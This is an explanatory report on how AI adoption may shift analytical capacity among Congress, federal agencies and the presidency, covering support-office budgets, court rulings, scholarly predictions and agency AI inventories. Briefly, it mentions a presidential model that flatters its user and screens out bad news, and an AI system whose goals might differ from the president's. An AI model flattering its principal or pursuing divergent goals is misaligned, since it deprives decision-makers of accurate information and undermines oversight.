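# AI Adoption in Executives, Legislatures and Courts, and the Balance of Analytical Capacity Between Them

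## How executives and legislatures differed before AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does clerical and analytical work in all three branches of government. Agencies use it to process claims and search records, legislative staff use it to summarise bills and answer letters, and judges' offices have begun to use it for research. An executive runs the programmes, employs most of the people and keeps most of the records, while a legislature has to fund those programmes, write the laws behind them and judge the results with a much smaller staff. Cheap AI analysis could add to the executive's lead, or it could let a small legislative staff do work that used to need a large one. Which happens depends largely on what each branch had before AI. The United States federal government is a useful case because its executive and legislature both publish budgets and headcounts.

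### Analytical capacity

Analytical capacity is a body's ability to gather information, analyse it, and check others' claims in time to act. The time limit is an important part of this definition. In the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024), a former legislative aide recalls that once leaders announced a vote, the office often had time only to Google the bill's subject and look for credible sources on what it would do to the home state. The aide had more material than anyone could read but no time to sift it.

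Analytical capacity differs from formal power. Congress can refuse an agency money, compel its officials to testify and rewrite its statute, but members still need analysis to judge whether the agency's cost forecast is any good. Good analysis can also influence an agency that the analyst has no authority over. Agencies are free to ignore recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive on Congress's behalf. Its acting head, Orice Williams Brown (2026), reported in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that agencies had carried out about 84 percent of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010, though some were presumably easy to accept.

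Analytical capacity also differs from AI adoption. A branch may have many AI tools but do little analysis if staff mostly use them to edit press releases, while another may analyse well with spreadsheets and experienced people. Licence counts measure purchasing, whereas measuring capacity would require knowing whether a tool let someone find or check something before a decision that they otherwise could not have.

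### Delegation and information asymmetry

Legislatures delegate much of the detail of government to agencies. A statute sets an aim, such as safe air, and the agency decides what level of pollution counts as safe. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) begins its account of modern American delegation in 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission because judges and legislators could not handle railroad rates quickly or skillfully enough.

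Delegation creates information asymmetry, because an agency knows more about its own programmes than its overseers do and holds the records. In 1987 two political scientists, Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast, and an economist, Roger Noll, argued that this makes it hard for elected politicians to tell whether an agency is serving their wishes or its own. The three saw procedure as the remedy, because a law that makes an agency give reasons and keep a record lets outsiders see some of what the agency sees. Caputo finds the same problem throughout the history of administrative law. New technology pushes government to become more sophisticated, which shuts out the people who are supposed to control it. Supreme Court justices have had the same difficulty. During the deliberations in *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go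 with the agency."

Besides secrecy, the volume of public material is a problem for legislative offices. Caputo's example is a recent revision of the national standard for fine particles in the air, which took three years to change one number. The agency processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble. The preamble is public, but an office with one aide covering the environment and several other subjects probably won't read it.

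McCubbins had already written, with Thomas Schwartz in 1984, the most influential account of how Congress oversees agencies. They distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which the legislature picks some piece of agency work and examines it through audits, hearings or visits, whether or not anybody has complained, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which it sets up rules that help other people spot trouble, such as rights to see documents, to comment and to sue, and waits for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms, because patrols use up time on agency conduct that bothers no voter, while alarms shift the work of watching onto people who have a stake in the matter. On this account, Congress had an effective system that took little of its time, which other scholars had mistaken for neglect.

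Fire-alarm oversight works less well when injured people can't tell that anything has gone wrong. Someone wrongly denied a benefit by a formula may never learn that a formula was used. Well-funded groups can also complain more easily than scattered individuals. And complaints save Congress less effort than they seem to, because someone still has to investigate them, and the agency accused usually holds the evidence.

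### The offices that work for Congress

Legislative support offices, the nonpartisan bodies that do research, conduct audits, estimate costs or draft bills for a legislature, do much of the checking. Congress has several, including the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which is part of the Library of Congress. CRS describes itself as shared staff for committees and members. Its experts write reports and confidential memoranda, brief members and testify. According to Citizen Portal, which publishes summaries of public hearings, CRS employs about 596 people and answers about 75,000 individual requests from congressional offices a year. If that is roughly right, each employee averages about 125 answers a year, which leaves little time for long original studies.

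GAO is the largest of Congress's support agencies and does most of the routine oversight. It studies federal programmes and spending. According to Brown, congressional requests and legal mandates accounted for at least 95 percent of its resources, and mandates made up about half of its ongoing work. In fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, GAO witnesses testified 46 times, and staff gave Congress technical help more than 640 times.

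The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what legislation would cost. The law requires an estimate for any measure that a committee reports and that may affect spending or revenue, so members normally have a figure that the executive did not produce. But CBO relies on the executive for some of its data. For years the Department of Education sent it income data on students with federal grants and loans, which CBO used to model those programmes. In summer 2024 the department began to receive some of that information directly from the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority. That made it federal tax information, which CBO has no statutory right to see. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told the House in 2026 that from that spring the change would significantly reduce the office's ability to analyse student aid (*Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*).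 CBO can lose data this way even if no one intends to withhold them. Better software would not recover the records, but Congress has the power to restore access by amending one section of the tax code.

Each chamber also has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys turn members' ideas into statutory text. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told appropriators that the House office had grown from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025. Members introduced 7,401 bills in the Congress of 2017–18 and 10,564 in that of 2023–24, a rise of 43 percent. The number of attorneys rose by about 45 percent over the same period, to 68, but Burke still reported backlogs. One reason is that introduced bills are only a fraction of the work. In 2023–24 the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. Another is that the attorneys' average experience fell from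 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in 2025, and the experts who draft in a given field of law also train the newcomers, which Burke called a "training bottleneck". Requests in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025 were 72 percent higher than in the same period two years earlier. The office has since opened a track on which clients can have their own text formatted without legal review.

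The table compares these offices. Its staff figures come from Brown, Swagel, Burke and Citizen Portal, and its funding figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

| Office | Main task | Staff | Funding, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Audits and evaluates | 3,353 full-time equivalents (fiscal 2026) | $811.9 million |
| CRS | Researches | about 596 | $136.1 million |
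| CBO | Estimates costs | 274 (March 2026) | $74.8 million |
| House Legislative Counsel | Drafts | 96 (April 2025) | $18.7 million |

The Senate's drafting office gets $9.4 million, about half of what its House counterpart gets. All five together receive about $1.05 billion, compared with about $1.66 billion for the Capitol Police and the Architect of the Capitol, which guard and maintain the buildings.

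### Staff and money on each side

Members also have their own staff, in personal offices and on committees. In fiscal 2026 Congress gave $850.0 million to House members' offices and $645.4 million to senators' offices, compared with roughly $460 million for the committees of both chambers. This matters for analysis because personal offices spend much of their effort on constituents, while committees house the specialists who write and oversee programmes. The spending bill that House appropriators approved in May 2026 would widen the gap by raising the allowance for members' offices by 5.9 percent and cutting funding for House committees, other than Appropriations, by 5.4 percent.

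In constant 2026 dollars, legislative branch funding fell 18 percent, from $6.69 billion in 2010 to $5.49 billion in 2013, and did not exceed its 2010 level until 2023. In 2026 it was $7.26 billion, about 0.4 percent of the federal discretionary budget. Those totals include police and building work, so they are a poor measure of how many analysts Congress can pay. GAO's budget is a better one. Its appropriation has stayed flat since 2024 while pay and health costs have risen. GAO's request for 2027 is 5.9 percent higher but would support only 3,210 staff, down 10.2 percent since the end of fiscal 2024. CBO was also shrinking, to about 268 positions, because it had to pay for security after an intruder got into some of its email in fall 2025.

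House lawmakers tried and failed in 2025 to cut GAO's funding nearly in half, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026). The May 2026 bill would cut it by 24.6 percent, to $611.9 million, and bar GAO from spending money on a lawsuit against the executive for withholding funds that Congress has appropriated, unless both chambers first pass a resolution authorising the suit. A committee amendment to give GAO more money failed 27 to 33, and the bill had not reached the House floor by the end of July.

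The executive is so much larger that small differences in counting don't matter. Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce* gave the federal personnel office's headcount as 2,035,344 civilian employees in January 2026, about 470 for each of the roughly 4,300 people in the table. This ratio overstates the executive's analytical advantage because most federal employees deliver services and do no analysis. But the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* notes that the count also leaves out contractors, the Postal Service, the intelligence agencies and uniformed military personnel.

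That headcount had been 2,313,216 in September 2024, so the executive lost 12 percent of its civilian staff in 16 months. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 major agencies, where nearly 378,000 people left during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by about 1 percent and the Department of Education by more than 45 percent. The cuts have barely narrowed the gap with Congress, at least in numbers, because GAO is losing staff at a similar rate. They may also have made oversight harder, since Congress gets most of its facts about programmes from the people who run them, and the Department of Education now has far fewer people to answer questions about student loans. The Small Business Administration and the US Agency for International Development did not give GAO the workforce data it requested for its audit.

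### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the subjects its members understood least. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how it worked. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The requesting committee received the full report, and every member could read a summary. The work ranged from quick advice to long analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OTA produced about 750 reports, roughly 33 a year, and by the end it cost $22 million annually, about $45 million in today's money. In 1995 the new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich cut off its funding as part of an effort to shrink government that began with Congress itself.

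GAO has since taken over part of the job. In 2019 it formed a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Brown listed 44 technology assessments finished or under way since that year, about six a year, on subjects from fusion energy to forensic algorithms. This is only roughly comparable with OTA's output, because OTA's total mixes long and short work and Brown's list omits GAO's two-page briefings. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

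In Kosar's view, Congress lost a broker with no stake in the outcome, who could point out to legislators what the interested parties had left out. Lobbyists and companies now do much of the explaining, and Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025. Germany, which kept its equivalent of OTA, offers some evidence that a standing office helps. It was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, though one quick report proves little about the quality of German legislation.

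Kosar's explanation for why Congress has never rebuilt the office is political. Congress can make its support offices any size it likes, but voters tend to think it has too many staff already, and few members want to argue with them. Money does not explain the inaction. Zach Graves, who wrote a 2018 paper with Kosar in favour of reviving the office, thinks a modern version would cost closer to $100 million a year, half of what the House bill would take from GAO.

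### *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*

When Congress closed OTA, it was still fairly safe to write vague statutes. Under the *Chevron* rule, judges accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous law by the agency in charge of it, so the agency's experts could settle what the drafters had left open. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but the statute's wording needs to make that clear to a judge.

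*Loper Bright* shifts work onto legislative drafters. BPC Action, the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, told Senate appropriators in its fiscal 2027 requests that the ruling requires more explicit delegations just as requests to the Senate's drafting office "have skyrocketed". It also asked for CRS to keep a running report on cases under the major questions doctrine, a related rule that agencies need clear authority from Congress before they decide issues of great public importance. The ruling took some legal power from agencies but did not give Congress the expertise to use it. To write a precise delegation about emissions modelling, for example, a committee needs to know which choices will be hard, and the people who know that mostly work at the agency.

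*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, concerns who controls those people. Congress had long placed some regulators under commissioners whom a president could dismiss only for cause, and the Court upheld that arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving such a cause. The Court held the firing lawful by six votes to three, as Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). DLA Piper, in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), interpreted the decision as allowing presidents to remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a separate, narrow ruling the same day, faulting the administration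 for denying a Federal Reserve governor the chance to argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

Independent commissions had given Congress expert advice from inside the executive branch that did not depend wholly on the president's goodwill. A chair whom the president can fire over unwelcome testimony has a reason to clear it with the White House first. It is too soon after the ruling to know how often that will happen, but if it does, Congress will rely more on its own analysts.

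Caputo reads both cases as attempts to make government easier to follow, with judges interpreting the law and voters able to hold one president responsible for what the agencies do. Caputo accepts that agencies had become too hard to oversee but thinks the Court chose the wrong remedy, because it sacrifices expertise for clarity. This criticism has some merit, since knowing whom to blame for a particulate standard is useful but doesn't help anyone work out whether the standard is right.

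### The pacing problem

Many people who work on congressional reform attribute Congress's weakness to its slowness with technology. The legal scholar Gary Marchant coined the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between technology, which often improves exponentially, and institutions, which by default adapt at a steady pace. Under this argument, an institution that adopts technology slowly falls further behind as the technology speeds up. In 2019, Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernising legislatures, distinguished three ways this affects Congress. As the Brennan Center summarises them, Congress fails to keep up with changes in industry and society, falls behind the executive branch, and is late to modernise its own operations.

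The gap in analytical capacity between Congress and the executive has changed much less evenly than Harris's argument about the executive branch implies. Late adoption inside Congress could help widen the gap, because an agency that can search its own files in minutes will have an answer ready before a committee has worked out what to ask. But Congress closed OTA in a single budget cycle, for political reasons. The House increased its number of drafting attorneys by more than half in about seven years once it decided to pay for them. The executive shed 12 percent of its civilian workforce in 16 months on presidential orders. CBO lost its student-aid data because an agency had improved its systems and an older statute did not allow for the change. Faster adoption by Congress would not have prevented any of these changes.

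## Three predictions about which branch gains from AI

Before AI, budgets, court rulings and presidential orders did the most to change the balance between Congress and the executive. Scholars have made three main predictions about how AI will change it: legislatures will write more detailed laws, a small staff will be able to check agencies' records, and the president will gain much tighter control of the bureaucracy. These predictions concern different activities, so more than one could come true.

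### More detailed laws

In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, a January 2025 essay in Schneier on Security, data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier start from the premise that demand for complicated legislation is growing. A Congress that distrusts the president wants to leave little to the president's appointees. Gridlock makes bills longer, because members and lobbyists treat any bill that can pass as a once-in-a-generation chance. Since *Loper Bright*, courts may not uphold a power that Congress leaves implicit.

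Legislators lack the staff to meet this demand, so they borrow text. Sanders and Schneier cite research which found that the US state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. A language model can draft clauses on many subjects, so an office could handle more of them at once. It can also work through thousands of pages, so each bill could settle more details. Sanders and Schneier think one such tool might help an office as much as several extra staff. They expect power to move towards the legislature, because the executive no longer makes the decisions that a legislature writes into statute.

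Their most striking evidence of the demand is that significant laws passed under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers, were 65 percent more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. The figure comes from *Power in Text* (Shaffer 2021), which covers nearly all federal laws from 1993 to 2014. Shaffer trained a program to find the actors (officials, agencies, committees and courts) named in each section of a law, and counted two as linked if the same section named both. A law's complexity was the average number of links per actor. A foreign aid law that makes the Secretary of State share a fund with the Defense Department and report to several committees scores higher than one that lets the Secretary decide alone.

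The 65 percent gap applies only to the roughly 18 percent of laws that the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress, mentioned in its summary. Shaffer found no clear difference among the rest. The gap for important laws was still over 50 percent with controls for policy area, the sponsor's ideology and other factors.

Shaffer's measure counts how many bodies share responsibility but ignores how precisely the law tells them what to do. A statute that made five agencies consult each other about "reasonable" standards could score high while settling almost nothing. So the 65 percent is decent evidence that Congress tries to restrain a president it opposes, since shared authority slows an agency and gives outside groups more time to raise the alarm, but weak evidence that Congress writes more detailed policy.

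*Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (Farhang, 2021) reviews more closely related research. John Huber and Charles Shipan found that state legislatures passed longer laws under divided government. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress, when government was divided, attached more limits, such as deadlines and reporting duties, to the powers it gave agencies. But Farhang's own data complicate Sanders and Schneier's conclusion. In major regulatory laws, the estimated number of separate commands (things a regulated party must or must not do) enacted per Congress rose from 159 in 1969 to 258 in 2008, and the text spelling them out grew even faster. Across the full data set, which starts in 1947, agencies had power to make rules, impose penalties or hold hearings for 88 percent of the commands. Congress was writing more detailed laws while giving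 agencies more to do, so an agency can have less choice on each point and still have more power overall.

The argument also assumes that legislators want to be specific and lack only the time. Sanders and Schneier themselves concede that there are "powerful political incentives for Congress to be vague". According to Governing's *Trying to Strengthen Congress, the Supreme Court Has Weakened It*, a vague phrase is often the most that members can agree on, and members believe that voters reward them for the positions they take rather than for what a law achieves. Announcing a broad goal and blaming the agency for the details is safer. A model can draft ten precise versions of a clause in a minute, but that doesn't help if the majority would split when forced to choose one.

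Sanders and Schneier reply that outside pressure will overcome this preference, because polarisation is entrenched and further court victories for unpopular industries would make voters demand that Congress fix the statutes. Cowburn, Hurka and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Divided We Legislate*. They used language models to rate the precision of all 44,346 public laws enacted from 1873 to 2025, and compared the ratings with the amount of party conflict in congressional speeches. More conflict went with more precise laws, and the association has strengthened in the modern era. But in laws that Congress has to pass and in the contested parts of omnibus bills, which package many subjects together, more conflict went with vaguer provisions. This exception is a problem for Sanders and Schneier, who themselves argue that gridlock pushes policy into a few huge bills.

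The pressure from *Loper Bright* has so far had little effect on drafting. Two years after the ruling, no chamber, committee or drafting office had changed how it writes delegations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026). A shortage of labour doesn't explain this well, because the clause the think tank proposes is only a few lines long, stating what an agency must regulate, by what date and for how many years. A committee could adopt it without anyone else's agreement, and the European Union already drafts its delegations from a standard template. The change may just take a long time, as the European Parliament's committees fought for about 20 years to get that system.

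### Cheaper oversight

Caputo is more interested in how Congress finds out what agencies do with its laws than in how it writes them. Caputo claims that AI can make agencies' records easier to understand, which is more modest than claiming that it can make Congress expert.

Caputo imagines a database of every major rule and the documents behind it. A congressional aide could ask in ordinary English which assumptions drive a cost estimate, what alternatives the agency considered and which words of the statute it relies on. The system could also learn each member's interests and flag relevant rules. If an agency began to interpret "stationary source", the phrase at issue in *Chevron*, to cover a new kind of pollution, a member could hear of it while the rule was new, instead of years later through a lawsuit. Congress could then amend the statute before a judge decided what it meant.

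The tool could also expose value judgements inside technical work. Suppose a hypothetical rule costs $4 billion today and prevents $10 billion of harm in 20 years. Economists discount future benefits. At 3 percent a year, the $10 billion is worth about $5.5 billion now and the rule passes a cost-benefit test. At 7 percent, it is worth about $2.6 billion and the rule fails. The choice of rate is partly a judgement about how much future harm matters, but it may appear only in a technical appendix. An aide with no training in economics could ask the tool which assumptions the result depends on and how it changes under different ones.

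Caputo concedes the main objection: "None of this substitutes for congressional will." Legislators may find oversight politically risky, or may prefer to leave an agency alone and blame it when things go wrong, and no software can compel them to do otherwise. But Caputo argues that if Congress does want to supervise agencies, AI makes this easier and lets Congress depend less on complaints.

How much this condition matters depends on why Congress avoids the routine checks that McCubbins and Schwartz called police patrols. AI could greatly reduce the time these checks take, but members would still get no credit from constituents for finding a dubious discount rate. A committee whose chair already wants to investigate an agency would probably use AI a lot, but it is less clear that AI would lead to many new investigations.

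The database is also limited to what the agency has written down and handed over. It would not solve CBO's student-aid problem, for instance, because the data never reach Congress. Agencies can also use AI to write longer documents. If a 200-page preamble grows to 2,000 pages, some of the saving disappears, although the extra length will be much less of a problem for a model than for an aide.

Caputo would have GAO, CRS and CBO develop and maintain the tools, and suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could supply independent technical analysis. The center is an odd choice for this purpose because it belongs to the Commerce Department, in the executive branch. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that Congress needs a body it alone controls, and proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority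 staff and some shared nonpartisan staff.

### Presidential control of the bureaucracy

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, predicts that AI will concentrate power in the presidency through five mechanisms. First, AI-enabled attacks create more emergencies, in which courts usually defer to presidents. Second, automated surveillance makes "perfect enforcement" possible, whereas agencies used to have to choose their cases because they had limited staff. Third, AI-written messages let the government dominate public debate, and current First Amendment law doesn't limit how much the government can say. Fourth, national security systems that even their designers can't fully explain operate in official secrecy and too fast for Congress to intervene. These four expand what a president can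 do. Rozenshtein considers the fifth, control of the bureaucracy, the most dramatic because it determines how the president uses the others.

Perfect enforcement is also a problem for Sanders and Schneier's prediction. Rozenshtein points out that Congress sets harsh penalties assuming that officials will let minor cases go. If a president can enforce every provision against everyone, a longer and more detailed statute may give the executive more power.

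The argument about bureaucratic control begins with the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct and dismiss the officials who exercise it. Rozenshtein was speaking eight months before *Trump v. Slaughter* gave presidents much of that legal power over agency heads. But Rozenshtein thinks the harder limit has always been practical. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". Millions of employees make decisions that no president hears about, and even a president who loves policy can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 issues.

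AI could remove this limit. Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would then use the model to check their memos, agendas and recommendations against what the president probably wants. The model could produce a position on wetlands permits or organic food labels even if the president had never thought about either. White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and use the reactions to correct it. In the strongest version of this system, career officials could not put a policy into effect until they had cleared it with the model.

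Parts of this already have a precedent. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting team, asked federal employees to list what they had done that week. Rozenshtein says DOGE used AI to judge whether their work was critical, but later added that the claim came from press reports and that it was unclear how far DOGE got.

That concession came in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith. Goldsmith doubted that anyone could train a model to reflect a president's wishes reliably. The example was a second US strike on a boat off Venezuela, which President Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences are unstable, and thought a model would add least in such prominent cases, where senior aides are already trying to please the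 president.

Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation. Officials from different agencies bring up facts the president didn't know, and a model of the president's existing views would not learn from that exchange. A sensible president might therefore want models trained on trusted cabinet secretaries, or on experts further down, which would restore some delegation. Rozenshtein accepted this possibility but thought it would still strengthen the White House. Goldsmith also doubted whether a president could trust a system whose goals might differ from the president's, and whether the US government was competent to build any of this within three to five years.

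Rozenshtein answers most of these points by saying that the claim is comparative. A president already relies on a long chain of people who misunderstand instructions, delay or have views of their own, so a model only needs to follow instructions more faithfully than they do. Rozenshtein conceded that government adoption could be slow, but said it could easily start with separate streams of decisions. An agency could run every asylum application through a scoring model, and a president could then adjust how strict the model was. Rozenshtein added that even a president 10 percent more powerful would be a very big deal to people who study executive power. Goldsmith found this weaker claim much easier to defend, and it is, but it falls far short of the complete control described in the lecture.

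Much of the harm to Congress would come from losing its sources inside the agencies. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that Congress has learned of many executive scandals because an employee spoke up, and that AI systems will not do so by default. They call AI "a centralizing technology" because data centres and models are easier to control than a large workforce. The executive can act as one body and has more tasks to give to AI, whereas Congress is famously "a 'they' not an 'it'". They also acknowledge that, as of May 2026, AI had not fundamentally transformed how the executive works.

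DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, he expects the larger gain to come from bringing information up to a single model in the Oval Office, with separate AI agents for subjects such as defence or the Treasury, each drawing on classified and unclassified data. Most restrictions on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. Congress could still attach conditions to the model's funding, such as a duty to keep records of what the president asked and what the model answered. DiNapoli's prediction bears more directly on analytical capacity than Rozenshtein's, because the president could query the whole government's records at once while a congressional committee waited for one agency to send its documents.

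Tighter control doesn't necessarily bring better analysis, however. A model that screens every memo for agreement with the president may also screen out bad news. DiNapoli warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government. The president could become more powerful while the executive as a whole got worse at finding things out.

Rozenshtein ends the lecture with remedies, though he admits he is more confident in the diagnosis. Congress could require agencies to get its approval before deploying highly capable AI, end emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless it renews them, and require a person to review critical decisions. But a president can veto such laws or interpret them narrowly, and a human reviewer may become a rubber stamp. Rozenshtein would also create an inspector general for AI, bring back OTA, expand CRS's expertise and give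 courts their own technical advisers. Although he is pessimistic about Congress, these proposals are much the same as Caputo's. He also suggests audits of government contractors and AI systems designed to refuse unlawful orders. His most ambitious proposal is that judges reconsider the unitary executive theory, but *Slaughter* has since moved the law the other way.

O'Keefe has worked out the approval idea in more detail. Congress would ban AI by default in sensitive areas such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, and the president would have to request an exception for each system, with test results and a list of permitted users. If a gridlocked Congress couldn't handle a request, the system would stay off. The harder part would be passing the ban, probably over a veto.

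### A worked example

All three arguments depend on how much each side gains relative to the other, so figures for one side are not enough. In a hypothetical example, an agency has 1,000 analysts and the legislature that oversees it has 20. If one unit of capacity is the work one analyst can do without AI, the agency starts with 1,000 units and the legislature with 20. The agency has 50 times the legislature's capacity and a lead of 980 units.

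| Case | Agency | Legislature | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 980 |
| Both gain 30% | 1,300 | 26 | 50 | 1,274 |
| Agency gains 20%, legislature 60% | 1,200 | 32 | 37.5 | 1,168 |
| Tools give 30%, but only half the legislature's staff use them | 1,300 | 23 | about 57 | 1,277 |

When both sides gain 30 percent, the ratio stays the same and the difference grows by 294 units, so whether AI appears to have widened the gap or changed nothing depends on which measure is quoted. Even when the legislature gains three times as much in percentage terms, the difference still grows.

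The share of an agency's work that legislative staff can check is usually a better guide to oversight than the number of checks. Suppose the agency produces 100 cost estimates a year and the staff can check 10 of them. If AI raises both sides' output by 30 percent, the agency produces 130 and the staff check 13, still one in ten. If the agency gains 20 percent and the staff 60 percent, the staff check 16 of 120, or about 13 percent. If the gain is 30 percent for both but only half the staff use the tools, they check 11.5 of 130, or about 9 percent. The absolute number also matters, because a committee whose staff can check 16 estimates may get through all of those that worry it most.

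The final case in the table is the most relevant to the pacing problem. Both sides have the same software, but the legislature falls behind because a smaller share of its staff use it. The average gain is the gain per user multiplied by the share of staff who use the tools. If half of the legislature's staff use them, each user needs a 60 percent gain to keep pace with an agency where everyone gains 30 percent.

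The checking burden, which is the expert time needed to verify and correct what AI produces, also has to be subtracted from the gain. An aide who saves ten hours on research but spends seven checking it gains three hours. Checking could be a bigger problem for a small office, which may have nobody who knows the subject well enough to do it. The example treats all analysts as working separately, so it leaves out the coordination that most worries Rozenshtein and DiNapoli. An agency whose capacity stayed at 1,000 could still become more powerful if the White House directed all of it towards one goal.

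### What would count as evidence

If Sanders and Schneier are right, the effect should appear in laws that pass. A rise in bills introduced would be weak evidence, since members can already introduce more than the drafting offices can comfortably handle. Better evidence would be statutes that settle questions earlier versions left to the agency, particularly in must-pass bills, where conflict has been associated with vagueness. Shaffer argues that everyday laws lack a divided-government gap because elaborate controls take effort, which legislators make only on issues their constituents notice. If AI greatly reduces that effort, the gap should begin to appear there too.

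Evidence for Caputo's prediction would include cases in which legislative staff used a tool to find something in an agency's records in time to change a rule, a budget or a hearing. More routine checks without more staff would also support it. Faster replies to constituents' letters would not, unless the office spent the saved time on oversight. If Congress had good tools for a few years and still mostly waited for complaints, that would suggest political will was the main constraint.

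In Rozenshtein's account, who controls the executive's AI systems matters more than how many there are. A tool that helps a clerk find a missing form gives the president no extra control. Stronger evidence for his view would be a White House model that officials had to consult, or a scoring system for benefits or asylum claims whose strictness political appointees could change centrally. Fewer leaks and less independent testimony from agency experts would also support it, though dismissals could produce the same result without any AI. Evidence against it would be agencies that each bought their own tools and used them much as before, or executive systems that reported automatically to congressional committees, a design O'Keefe and colleagues list among their open research questions.

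## AI in US federal agencies

Federal agencies are the first place to look for signs that AI is adding to the executive's analytical lead. They have money to buy tools and records to use them on, and they have been under orders since December 2020 to list their AI uses. The lists have grown fast, and most of the largest agencies now offer a chatbot to thousands of employees. But hardly anyone has measured how much more analysis the agencies do as a result.

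### The use case inventory

US federal agencies must report their AI uses each year in a public list called the use case inventory. President Trump introduced the requirement by executive order in his first term, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the president's behalf, sets the reporting rules.

OMB's current policy on agencies' use of AI is memo M-25-21 of April 2025, which replaced a Biden administration memo. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) summarises its requirements. Agencies must keep the inventory up to date, write a policy on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) and plan how to remove obstacles to adoption. They must also identify high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious legal or practical effects, such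 as who gets a benefit. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must assess its likely effects and adopt minimum safeguards, although the agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these in writing.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) sets out how agencies compile the list of their AI uses. For each use, they fill in a form with the problem the AI addresses, what it produces, who built it and its stage. A use is in pre-deployment while the agency is developing or buying it, and after that it is a pilot, deployed or retired. Agencies should include a use if they are unsure whether to report it. They may keep entries out of the public version on legal grounds, but not to avoid embarrassment.

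The form has a field for "expected benefits" but none for the number of users or measured results. A tool that one laboratory is considering buying therefore counts the same as one that thousands of claims staff use every day.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which are very large users, also don't report to the inventory, and the rules exempt most basic and applied research. For 2025, OMB also let agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively, once for the whole agency. These include drafting briefings, summarising long reports, searching the agency's own information and writing code. Those uses are the most likely to raise an ordinary analyst's output, so the inventory's total is a poor guide to analytical capacity.

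### Growth

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) attributes them to 41 agencies and finds that the total was 69 percent higher than in 2024 and about five times the 710 reported for 2023. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the same total but counts 56 agencies and reports growth of 105 percent. The growth rates differ because Government Executive uses a 2024 total of 1,757, apparently an earlier count, while Brookings' percentage implies about 2,130. The 56 agencies may include some that sent OMB only the collective form or a notice that they use no AI.

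Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425, the biggest jump of any agency. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quoted a NASA spokeswoman as saying that there had been no major change in how much AI the agency used, and that it had begun to list research and development projects. The Energy Department's list rose from about 80 to 340. Both agencies' totals had fallen the year before, and their officials told GAO this was because the definition of research had been clarified.

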